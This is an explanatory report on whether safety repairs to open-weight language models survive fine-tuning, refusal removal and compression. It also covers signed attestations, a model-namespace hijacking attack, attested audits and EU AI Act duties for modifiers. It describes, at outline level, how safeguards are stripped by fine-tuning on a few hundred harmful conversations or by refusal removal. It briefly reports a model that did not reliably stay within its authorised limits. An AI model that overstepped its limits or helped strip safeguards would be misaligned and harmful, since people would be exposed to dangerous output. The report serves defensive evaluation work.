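The researchers then fine-tuned Meta's original Llama 3 8B Instruct and four probe-trained versions on 400 conversations. They repeated each run three times and scored the answers to 40 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful. In a separate test, they applied a common method of removing refusals. The table shows scores before and after each change for the original model and two probe-trained versions.

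| Version of Llama 3 8B | Refusal removal | Fine-tuning on harmless conversations only | Fine-tuning with 40% harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original | 0.09 → 0.76 | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.11 → 0.83 |
| Trained with 16 probes, updated at each step | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.83 | 0.09 → 0.70 |
| Trained with one probe, refitted from scratch at each step | 0.20 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.91 | 0.08 → 0.82 |

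The starting scores vary between tests, partly because the researchers used a newer judge for the fine-tuning runs. This variation is small compared with the increases from 0.09 to 0.83 and from 0.08 to 0.91, so noise is very unlikely to explain those increases.

Before the fine-tuning, all three versions looked about equally safe. A developer who saw only those scores could not have known that fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations would leave one almost unchanged and make the other two dangerous. Which version is safest also depends on the kind of alteration, so a company that tested only one kind could pick the wrong model. The version trained with 16 probes resisted refusal removal far better than Meta's original, but lost its safety after harmless fine-tuning, which the original withstood.

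The models differ in more than the training method, so the comparison doesn't establish that probes cause fragile safety and ordinary refusal training doesn't. Meta's model kept the safety training it had received before its release, whereas the researchers added safety to a stripped copy by training a small adapter and merging it into the weights. They suggest that further fine-tuning may override such a small update, but they have not tested this explanation. One test would be to restore the stripped copy's refusals with conventional training, using an adapter of the same size, and then fine-tune it on the same conversations. If it also lost its safety, the training method would not be the main cause.

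The choice of conversations may also have limited the damage to Meta's model. They came from Magpie, a collection produced by prompting chat models that already had safety training. If some of those were Llama models, the conversations would resemble what Meta's model already writes, and training on them would probably change it less than training on conversations from another source.

Meta's model was not hard to corrupt either. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, every model in the experiment scored between 0.66 and 0.87, and the original was among the worst.

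The result should worry anyone who repairs models, because many repairs resemble the probe-trained versions more than Meta's original. The makers of Wren-8B, for example, also trained an adapter on a finished model and merged it in. This experiment doesn't show whether their repair would fail in the same way, but they could test it.

### Stress-testing a repair

A small company can't spend a million dollars attacking its own model, and for most repairs it doesn't need to. Wren-8B 1.0 is already public, so anyone who wants a version without safeguards can make one from it. Altering 1.1 would give them nothing new unless the repair had also made the model more capable. A test like OpenAI's is most useful before a first release or an update that adds abilities. Testing whether the repair survives ordinary fine-tuning is much cheaper, and the company could do it for every candidate.

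It could choose a few kinds of harmless data that downloaders are likely to use, fine-tune versions 1.0 and 1.1 on each, and repeat the role-play test. Each figure in this invented example is an average over three fine-tuning runs.

| Harmful answers in 200 | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 24 | 8 |
| After fine-tuning on customer-service chats | 25 | 10 |
| After fine-tuning on short stories | 27 | 25 |

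The repair survives training on the customer-service chats, but training on the short stories removes nearly all of it, possibly because the stories are full of dialogue in which characters say whatever the plot requires, much like the requests that exposed the fault. The company could include stories in the repair training, but it would then need a different collection of stories for the next test.

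If the repair still failed, the company could apply the rule for compressed copies and publish 1.1 with a warning, unless fine-tuned copies of 1.1 were clearly worse than those of 1.0. It could also publish the repair's training examples, so that people who fine-tune the model can mix them with their own data.

The company could also offer version 1.1 through its own servers for a few weeks before uploading the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend more research on such staged releases, which let a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the weights are public. The company would learn how people use the repaired model but little about fine-tuned copies, because its users could not make any.

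### Modified copies on Hugging Face

Public hubs already hold many models with their safeguards removed. Hugging Face was hosting more than 6,500 of them in July, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article the news site Transformer published on 11 November. That figure counts models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". CBS News' higher count used a different method and date, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the total is rising or falling.

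Both counts depend on what uploaders choose to write, so they would miss a model whose safeguards had been removed if the uploader gave it an innocent name. The labels also cover very different models. Wallace and colleagues even list R1 1776, which was given a political repair, among their examples of "uncensored" versions. Researchers also use models with their safeguards removed, as the probe experiment shows.

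According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many other models without safeguards remained. He describes how the hub follows its own content policy on uncensored models as an emerging challenge that has become more pressing since Nvidia bought the company. He also quotes George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that open-weight models were nearly as good as the best hosted ones and available to anyone "with no guardrails". CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, so Kurtz has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

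Such a policy is hard to enforce. Deleting every model with one of these tags would also remove research models and harmless ones, and uploaders could avoid deletion by leaving out the tag. Testing each upload would be more accurate but far more expensive. A hub can more easily act against models that their makers openly advertise for crime. The makers of Wren-8B could report a dangerous derivative, but they should not count on Hugging Face to remove it when they make a release decision.

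OpenAI had more room to wait with a hosted model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) covers the company's decision to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The concern was the model's own behaviour rather than what others might do with its weights, which OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI can correct the fault and test the model again before releasing it. If it misses something, it can still roll the model back, as it did with GPT-4o. With gpt-oss, it had to finish its tests before uploading the weights.

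## Signed records: tying test results to exact files

People often find a published model as a copy, which may have a different name, lower precision or extra training. Somebody who finds Wren-8B 1.1 on a stranger's page, next to the company's test results, needs to know whether the results apply to those files. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that developers sign statements about each artifact and that receivers check those statements before using it. Their four-page paper presents a design, one worked scenario and planned experiments, but no results.

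### Claims, signatures and the receiver's gate

The developer computes a digest of the artifact and puts it in one statement with claims about the artifact, such as which data was used in training. The developer then signs the statement so that nobody can attach the claims to other files unnoticed. This signed statement is called an attestation.

The developer signs the statement with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes a single character of the statement, the check fails. Tan and colleagues use Sigstore, a system that links each signature to an online login, such as a work email account, and records it in a public log.

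They divide the claims into two groups:

- Training claims describe how the developer made the artifact: the data, code, software versions, settings, hardware and training logs.
- Release claims describe what the receiver is getting: the name, version and digest, the file format, any program code inside, the results of malware scans, a summary of tests, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access.

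The test summary matters most for a repaired model, but it is one of the least developed parts of the design. Tan and colleagues ask only for minimal checks, such as regression tests, and their digests. A digest shows that nobody has changed the summary, but a receiver still has to read the summary to judge the repair.

The company's own promotion gate compares a candidate's scores with thresholds. Tan and colleagues also call the receiver's checking program a promotion gate, but this one checks the file format, verifies any signatures and scans for malicious code. It then allows the artifact, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the decision.

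In one scenario, a team downloads a stranger's unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when someone loads the weights. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, so the team can convert the files to a safer format or ask for signed claims. The team may also load the model in an isolated environment. If the model then tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

The planned experiments would use known attacks and count how many of their steps trigger at least one rule. They would also count false alarms on harmless artifacts, which is just as important because a gate that quarantined every file would score 100% on the first measure. Tan and colleagues don't assume that every artifact will have reliable signed claims. Without them, the gate falls back on scans and cautious loading, which can't show whether a repair worked.

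### A signed test record for Wren-8B 1.1

The makers of Wren-8B could attach their safety evidence to version 1.1 with a record like this one. The details are invented.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Files | A separate digest for the weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template |
| Attack test | 8 harmful answers to 200 role-play requests, against 24 for version 1.0 |
| Other tests | 18 of 250 harmless requests refused; 396 of 500 maths questions correct |
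| Conditions | 16-bit weights, temperature 0.8, one response per prompt, no added safety instruction |
| Prompts and responses | A digest of each collection |
| Judge | Its exact version and a digest of its instructions |
| Thresholds | Attack success at most 5%, over-refusal at most 8%, maths at least 78% |
| Signer | The company's release account |

The company may want to keep its prompts private so that nobody trains a model on them. If it later shows them to an auditor, the auditor can check them against the digest in the record to confirm that the company hasn't swapped them. The company could also sign its thresholds and enter them in the public log before the final test, so that outsiders could see that it hadn't relaxed them after a bad result.

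Suppose a firm that makes software for theatres wants to use version 1.1. It sets its gate to require a signature from the company's release account and a test record showing attack success of at most 5% for the exact files. If the model meets these requirements, the gate allows it. If the test record is missing, the gate quarantines the model until somebody finds the record or repeats the test. If files listed as the originals have digests that differ from the signed ones, the gate blocks them.

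### The record and four copies

The same firm might instead find one of four copies that other people have made.

| Copy | Do the weights match the signed digest? | What the firm can verify | Do the company's scores apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mirror | Yes | The files, the signer and the record | Yes, under the test conditions |
| Renamed repository | Yes | The same, despite the different name | Yes, under the test conditions |
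| 4-bit copy | No | Perhaps an unchanged tokenizer or template | No |
| Fine-tuned derivative | No | Perhaps some unchanged files or layers | No |

The firm doesn't need to trust the person who uploaded an exact mirror. It can compute the digests itself and compare them with the signed record, which gives it the same assurance as downloading from the company's own page.

The renamed repository contains the same model under a name such as "StageWriter-8B". The signed record still uses the name "Wren-8B 1.1", but the digests show that the model files are the same. If the uploader has rewritten the model card, that file's digest will differ. The company should therefore record a digest for each file. A single digest for the whole folder would show only that something had changed, not whether it was a corrected spelling mistake or altered weights.

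The company's signature can't help the firm check the weights in the 4-bit copy. The uploader may say that they came from version 1.1, but the original's digest can't confirm this even if it's true. A digest doesn't measure how much a file has changed, so a 4-bit copy and an unrelated model fail the check in the same way. Even saving the same weights in another file format would produce a different digest.

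Even if the firm could confirm the origin, the company's scores would not apply to the 4-bit copy, since compression can undo a repair, as it did with R1 1776. The uploader could test the copy and sign a new record, but the firm would then have to decide whether to trust the uploader.

Fine-tuning leaves the firm in much the same position, with one possible exception. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that can compute a digest for each layer of a model as well as for the whole. If someone retrained only the last four layers, the firm could confirm that the others still matched. But it couldn't conclude that the repair had survived, because retraining four layers may be enough to change how the model answers. If the derivative comes as a separate adapter, the firm can verify the base model completely, but it still needs to test the two together.

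### What a signature can and cannot prove

People can easily assume too much from a message that a model is "verified". The table separates four questions a receiver might have.

| Question | Can a valid signature answer it? |
|---|---|
| Are these the same files? | Yes, if the receiver computes the digests and compares them with the signed ones |
| Who signed them? | Yes, as far as the receiver trusts the key or login behind the signature |
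| Was the test really run? | No, it shows only that the signer claims so |
| Is the model safe? | No |

The receiver has to know in advance whose signature to expect, because a criminal can sign a malicious model with their own valid key and the check will succeed.

Microsoft's researchers uploaded WizardLM-2 without the toxicity test. If Microsoft had signed the model then, people could have used the valid signature to check later copies, but not to learn anything about the model's toxicity.

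Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that a digest identifies a program but doesn't guarantee anything about what it does. Tan and colleagues also note that checking a file's integrity can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. If the developer's own training introduced the backdoor, the signed files already contain it.

A signature also remains valid after the developer withdraws the model. If Wren-8B's developer found a serious fault in version 1.1, everyone's copy would still pass the signature check. The developer could sign a withdrawal notice for the same digests, and a gate that checked for such notices could then block the faulty files whatever they were named.

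### Why a repository name is weak identification

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of the author's account name and the model's own name. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, showed that after an author deletes an account, someone else can register the same account name. The new owner can then create a model with the old name and supply different files to every program that still downloads the model by that name.

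The takeover is harder to notice if the original author transferred the model to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. Once a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and the same programs download the stranger's files.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI still offered models from Hugging Face whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their computers. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the isolated environment running it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers also found thousands of open-source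 projects that referred to models under names anyone could register.

The researchers removed their code after each demonstration and didn't report any criminal use of the method. They told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google has since scanned daily for models whose authors have disappeared and stopped users from deploying those models. When the researchers published their findings that September, they said the wider risk remained. They advise developers to pin a commit or keep a copy in a trusted place.

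A signature would also help, because a stranger who registers an old name doesn't get the original author's signing key or login. But it protects only receivers who require one, because the stranger can leave the signature out if a program accepts unsigned models. Posting digests on the model's own page is weaker still, because whoever takes over the page can replace the digests along with the files.

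### Signing tools in use

Developers can use existing signing software instead of building their own. On 4 April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), it works with models of any format and size. OpenSSF (2025) thanks contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among others.

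The developer signs a folder of model files with one command. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the receiver checks the signature with another command, specifying the identity they expect and the login service that confirmed it. Google (2025) describes a narrow purpose for signing, which is to let users verify that they have exactly the model its developers created.

OpenSSF reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, and Google's Kaggle have integrated the signing format, although it describes the work with Kaggle as an experiment in making signing easier. NVIDIA tells NGC users to check a model themselves by downloading it, its signature and the company's public certificate, then running the verification command. The makers of Wren-8B could sign version 1.1 and upload the signature to Hugging Face alongside the model files, but probably few downloaders would check it unless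 their software did so automatically.

Gan and Ghodsi report that computing the digests on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds for a model with 1.6 billion weights, so Wren-8B might take a minute or two. Their software computes them on a GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs the model, and was up to 269 times faster. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a similar improvement for a 100-gigabyte model, from minutes to seconds. The delay would hardly matter for a single download, but it would be noticeable in a service that checked its models each time it loaded them.

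### Running the test on attested hardware

A company could invent its test results and sign them. Researchers have proposed making this harder by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. The hardware measures the program inside and signs a report with a key that the owner can't extract.

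In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built such a system for safety benchmarks. The developer loads the model, and an auditor loads the test program and prompts. The system runs the test and publishes a signed report containing the result and the digests of the model, program and prompts. Neither side needs to show its files to the other. Wren-8B's weights are already public, but the auditor could still keep the prompts secret so that the company couldn't train on them.

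The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It was slow and expensive because its protected environment could not use a GPU.

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Protected environment, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary machine, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 |

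By the prices in Schnabl and colleagues' table, the protected test cost about 48 times as much as the test on a GPU and 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor. Their introduction gives the GPU figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU.

Wren-8B's 200 role-play requests could produce up to 400,000 tokens, at a maximum of 2,000 each. At these rates, the protected test would cost about $23 and take two and a half days, while the same test on a GPU would cost 50 cents and take about half an hour. Using a model as the judge would add to the cost and time. The company could afford $23 for a final test, but not for every candidate it tries.

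Newer hardware can protect a GPU as well. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 and tested models with about 4 to 8 billion weights. Producing the signed evidence added less than 11% overhead to common operations. This figure excludes the overhead of the protected environment, because the baseline ran in the same environment without producing evidence. Data that didn't fit in protected memory took much longer to check. Measuring a large text collection record by record lengthened one calculation from 332 to 577 minutes, while measuring it once in memory added only a few seconds. A few hundred safety prompts would easily fit in memory.

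Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that nobody physically tampers with the machine. That assumption is weakest when the company being checked owns the machine, so a test on an independent provider's hardware would be more convincing.

Attested hardware can provide good evidence that a particular test produced a particular result, but it can't show that the test was a good one. Imamura also warns that a developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. He recommends that receivers specify in advance which tests they require. His prototype checked Python code with a security scanner. The design also allows for model weights, but he did not test it on them.

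The makers of Wren-8B would need to agree on the prompts, judge and number of attempts with an outside auditor before the test. They could still practise on similar prompts in private. The attested result would show how version 1.1 did on the agreed test, but not how many earlier candidates had failed.

### Matching tests to hosted models

People who use a model through a company's servers can't compute a digest of its weights. *Silent Updates* examined disclosures by nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Seven published quantitative safety metrics, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model that was evaluated.

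OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 is typical in not saying which dated version produced its scores. It lists results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while programmers can request a dated version, "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic came closest to linking scores to a specific release, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the company evaluated the final released version. But some of the report's figures on dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Users also can't independently check that the server is running the version they requested.

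Repeating the tests could partly make up for this, but six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. One rater assigned the study's scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind them. The scores cover only public information, and a provider may keep exact records internally. The zero is still fairly convincing because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

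Better matching is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a digest of its contents and keeps old versions available. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential AI service runs a model in a protected environment and publishes a policy that outsiders can verify, which names the approved model, software and system prompt.

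Published weights make the problem much easier, because anyone who downloads Wren-8B 1.1 can compute the digests without the company's permission, and can run the tests again if the company releases the prompts. People who use the model through somebody else's server lose this advantage. *Silent Updates* also examined seven hosting companies and found that only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it ran each model. Together AI served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq offered the same model without stating the precision.

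### Tracing a derivative to its source

A derivative has its own digest, so somebody has to record where it came from. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a signed record for every step in a model's history. Each record contains digests of the step's input and output files and a digest of the previous record. A receiver can follow these records back from a derivative to the original model and its training data.

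The Atlas prototype used protected hardware and a public log to record the fine-tuning of two kinds of language model, including one for ranking search results. Training took less than 8% longer, and storing earlier checks reduced verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary. Their system could not yet fully cover work done on GPUs, which most large models need.

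The systems that run tests on protected hardware can also record conversions. Chantasantitam and colleagues' design covers fine-tuning and quantisation, and Schnabl and colleagues' system can certify that a 4-bit file came from a particular original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then test the 4-bit copy and use the result as an approximation for the full model. But the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of R1 1776 behaved very differently, so a receiver would be wrong to transfer a score from one to the other, even if a certificate correctly linked the two files.

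These systems also depend on the people who make derivatives. The hobbyist who compressed Wren-8B on a home computer probably has no suitable hardware and little reason to rent it. They could more simply publish the exact conversion program, version and settings. If the conversion always produces identical files, anyone can repeat it on the signed original and compare the digests. This would work less well for fine-tuning, because small differences in hardware or software can change the final weights.

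If the hobbyist's copy had a reliable record of its origin, users could learn that it came from version 1.1 and find any withdrawal notice for that version. Somebody would still need to test the compressed files.

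## Who must retest a modified model: European rules and voluntary guidance

European law rarely requires the person who compressed or fine-tuned a model to test it. The EU AI Act places most duties on a model's provider, usually the person or company that developed the model and put it on the European market. Someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only after a very large amount of extra training. Even then, the Act requires a full risk assessment only for the most advanced models.

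### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act recognises that people can fine-tune one model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the person who fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission answers this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission enforces the rules for models and bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

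The rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission normally counts a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, or FLOP (single calculations). The developer who uploads such a model to a public hub, not the hub itself, is the model's provider, even if the developer is outside the EU.

Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission treats a modification as an indicator of such a change if it took more than a third of the compute (the total number of calculations) used to train the original.

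A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Fine-tuning normally leaves N unchanged, so N cancels when one divides the compute for the modification by the compute for the original. In practice, the question is whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as much text as its developer did.

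Suppose the makers of Wren-8B trained it on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold for a modifier is then 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train the model on about 3.3 trillion tokens. The table compares three invented modifications by outsiders.

| Modification | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair with 10,000 examples, three passes | 30 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | About 110,000 times too small |
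| Removal of safeguards with 400 conversations, three passes | 1.2 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁶ | About 2.8 million times too small |
| Further training on Portuguese text | 4 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.2 times the threshold |

The person who taught the model Portuguese would probably become a provider, even though the model may be no more dangerous than before, while the person who removed its safeguards would not. A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it may use a third of 10²³ FLOP as the threshold instead, which is still about 23,000 times the compute used for the repair.

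The guidelines leave some room for exceptions, since the one-third test is only an indicator and the Commission promises to consider each case individually. Removing the safeguards from a very capable model, for example, could significantly change its systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states more firmly that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than a third of the original compute. Somebody far below the threshold can therefore be fairly confident that the Commission won't treat them as a provider.

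A modifier who does cross it has duties only for the modification. They must document their changes, have a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data.

### Repairs by the original developer

The one-third test doesn't apply to a developer's own repairs. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after its main training run starts, including compression and merging, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Wren-8B 1.1 is therefore legally the same model as 1.0, although it is a different checkpoint with different safety evidence.

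The company normally has to keep the model's technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date. It is exempt if it releases the model free of charge under an open-source licence, publishes the weights and explains the model's architecture and use. A licence that allows only non-commercial use would not qualify. An exempt company would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but these rules would not require it to test version 1.1 for safety.

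Different rules apply to products built with a model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a new use can move a system into a higher risk category. A firm that turned Wren-8B into a tool for choosing job applicants could have duties that the model's developer doesn't.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times the compute used to train Wren-8B. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks throughout each model's life, even if they publish the weights under an open-source licence. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because a repaired version counts as the same model, a repair does not seem to bring that deadline forward.

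On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that it can inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request a recall, though a recall wouldn't reach downloaded copies.

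The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose AI on 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026, which is probably an error. The Commission can revise or withdraw the guidelines, so modifiers should check for a newer version before relying on the one-third test.

### Reusing evidence under the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its safety and security rules. A provider that signs up must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market and send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In later assessments, it doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

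Signatories to the Code have fewer duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. An earlier draft of the Code seems to have used the term "safely derived" for a related idea. One version of METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for companies, has a section with that title. In the 2025 version, which METR updated after the final Code came out, the section is called "Similarly safe or safer models".

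The signatory first needs a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the safety rules came out in July 2025, or it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

The signatory then compares the new model with the reference:

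- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant short benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

A higher score counts against the model here because the benchmarks measure its capabilities. A copy without safeguards might match the original's capabilities and so pass this comparison, but it would fail the last condition.

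A signatory that uses the category must justify this in the Model Report. It then doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to the model or publish a summary of the report. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it can also skip the usual independent evaluation.

### Two repaired copies of Heron-400B

Suppose a large company that has signed the Code publishes Heron-400B, another invented model. It has 400 billion weights, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes that it has systemic risk.

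The company first corrects the model's tendency to invent book titles. It can probably use the old version as the reference, run the short benchmarks on the new one and rely on most of its earlier evidence. It should still check that the repair has not weakened any safeguards.

Later, a user discovers that Heron-400B gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent when asked to write them as dialogue in a play. The old version can no longer serve as a safe reference for chemical weapons, because there is now good reason to think its risk is unacceptable. The category is therefore least useful for repairing the most serious flaws. The old version could still be the reference for another risk, such as cyberattacks, because signatories compare models separately for each risk.

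The discovery would also affect the Model Report, which signatories must update when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. Examples include a serious incident, a material change through further training, and evidence that the earlier assessment was materially wrong. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the signatory must finish a full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

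The required assessment could delay an urgent repair while people continue to download the faulty version. The AI Office can let a signatory submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the signatory provides an interim report, but the signatory must still do the assessment. Meanwhile, the signatory could restrict or withdraw the old version. The Code lists both measures as possible responses to an unacceptable risk.

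Even without a new fault, signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk they have identified.

Suppose a stranger uploads a copy of Heron-400B and claims to have repaired the nerve-agent fault with a few thousand examples. The modification is far below the one-third threshold, so the stranger does not have to give anyone an assessment or a report. A "similarly safe" label on the copy's model card would have no standing under the Code.

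If the stranger had trained the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, the Commission would probably treat them as the provider of a model with systemic risk. They would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and assess the model. To use the original model as a safe reference, they would need to sign the Code and have all the information required for a full assessment. The public weights are only part of that information, so the company would have to share unpublished details of its training and tests.

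The original provider has to consider modifications that take little compute before it publishes the weights. Signatories must choose safeguards that can withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how they release the model. The Commission assigns responsibility to those who modify a model heavily because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change the risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effect of training on a few hundred harmful examples, much as OpenAI did when it altered gpt-oss before release. Wren-8B is too small for anyone to have an equivalent duty.

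Signatories must also monitor their models after release. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that this can include analysing how people use a model. The Code also suggests watching public forums and software repositories, which could reveal how people use downloaded copies.

The Code also requires companies to decide who is responsible for this work. Usually, at least one executive supports and monitors risk management without also running research or product development, so the person who wants to release a repair isn't the only one judging whether it needs more testing. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, includes a checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

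### Voluntary duties for adapters and hubs

Before the EU rules took effect, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, proposed dividing responsibility more widely. Its guidance, first released in 2023, was mainly for companies that train models. During a public consultation, people said it also needed to consider others who alter or distribute models.

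In April 2024 the coalition and GitHub, a site for sharing software, brought together 50 experts to discuss the problem, according to Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* (2024). *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), published that July, reports the results. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) followed in November and spread responsibility for reducing risk among the groups in the table.

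| Group in the 2024 guidance | Example | Position under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The makers of Wren-8B | Provider |
| Model adapter | A hobbyist who fine-tunes it | Provider only after a very large modification |
| Hosting service | Hugging Face | Not the provider of models that others develop and upload |
| Application developer | A firm that builds it into theatre software | May be the provider of an AI system |

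Voluntary guidance suits small modifications better than the European rules do, because it gives hubs and people who adapt models a role however little compute a change takes. For example, a hobbyist could test a modified copy and Hugging Face could display the result, but nobody can fine the hobbyist for ignoring the guidance.

Partnership on AI does not appear to have revised its guidance since, and the newest post listed on its *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page dates from November 2024. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes later work that builds on the guidance and examines how companies share information after release, including incident reports and user feedback. Several leading organisations were working out what to share, but the rest had been slow to start.

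### Should compute or behaviour trigger a retest?

The main argument for a compute threshold is that people can apply it without testing the model. A fine-tuner can estimate the compute from the amount of training text before starting. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, argued in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* that the guidelines give developers of all sizes legal certainty. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that many European businesses modify existing models and that small changes shouldn't bring undue burdens.

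These are good reasons not to impose all of a provider's duties on a hobbyist, but they are weaker reasons to excuse the hobbyist from testing, because a modification that uses little compute can still add risk. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. Compute is an even worse proxy for whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, because training on a few hundred examples can change that.

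*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the change in behaviour as part of a broader assessment. A regulator could compare the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, or use compute and training data as indirect measures. The European Commission (2025) said this study and five others informed its guidelines, but the proposal is not the Commission's official position.

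Comparing capabilities alone would miss some dangerous changes, such as the removal of refusals from gpt-oss. Comparing answers could reveal this, but only if the questions included harmful requests. Comparing answers could also raise false alarms, because a model fine-tuned to write in verse would word almost every answer differently without becoming more dangerous.

A behavioural rule would also require people to test a model to find out whether they had to do a full assessment. The test need not take much computing power. It would be harder to agree on the prompts, the judge and the amount of change that counts, and to stop developers from training on the official prompts.

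The EU could use both kinds of trigger by keeping the one-third test for the full set of provider duties and requiring a short safety comparison from anyone who publishes a modified version of a model with systemic risk. If a publisher openly advertises the removal of safeguards, no test would be needed to show that the model had changed. An anonymous uploader could ignore the new rule as easily as the present one, so it would work best if hubs asked for the results before making a model public.
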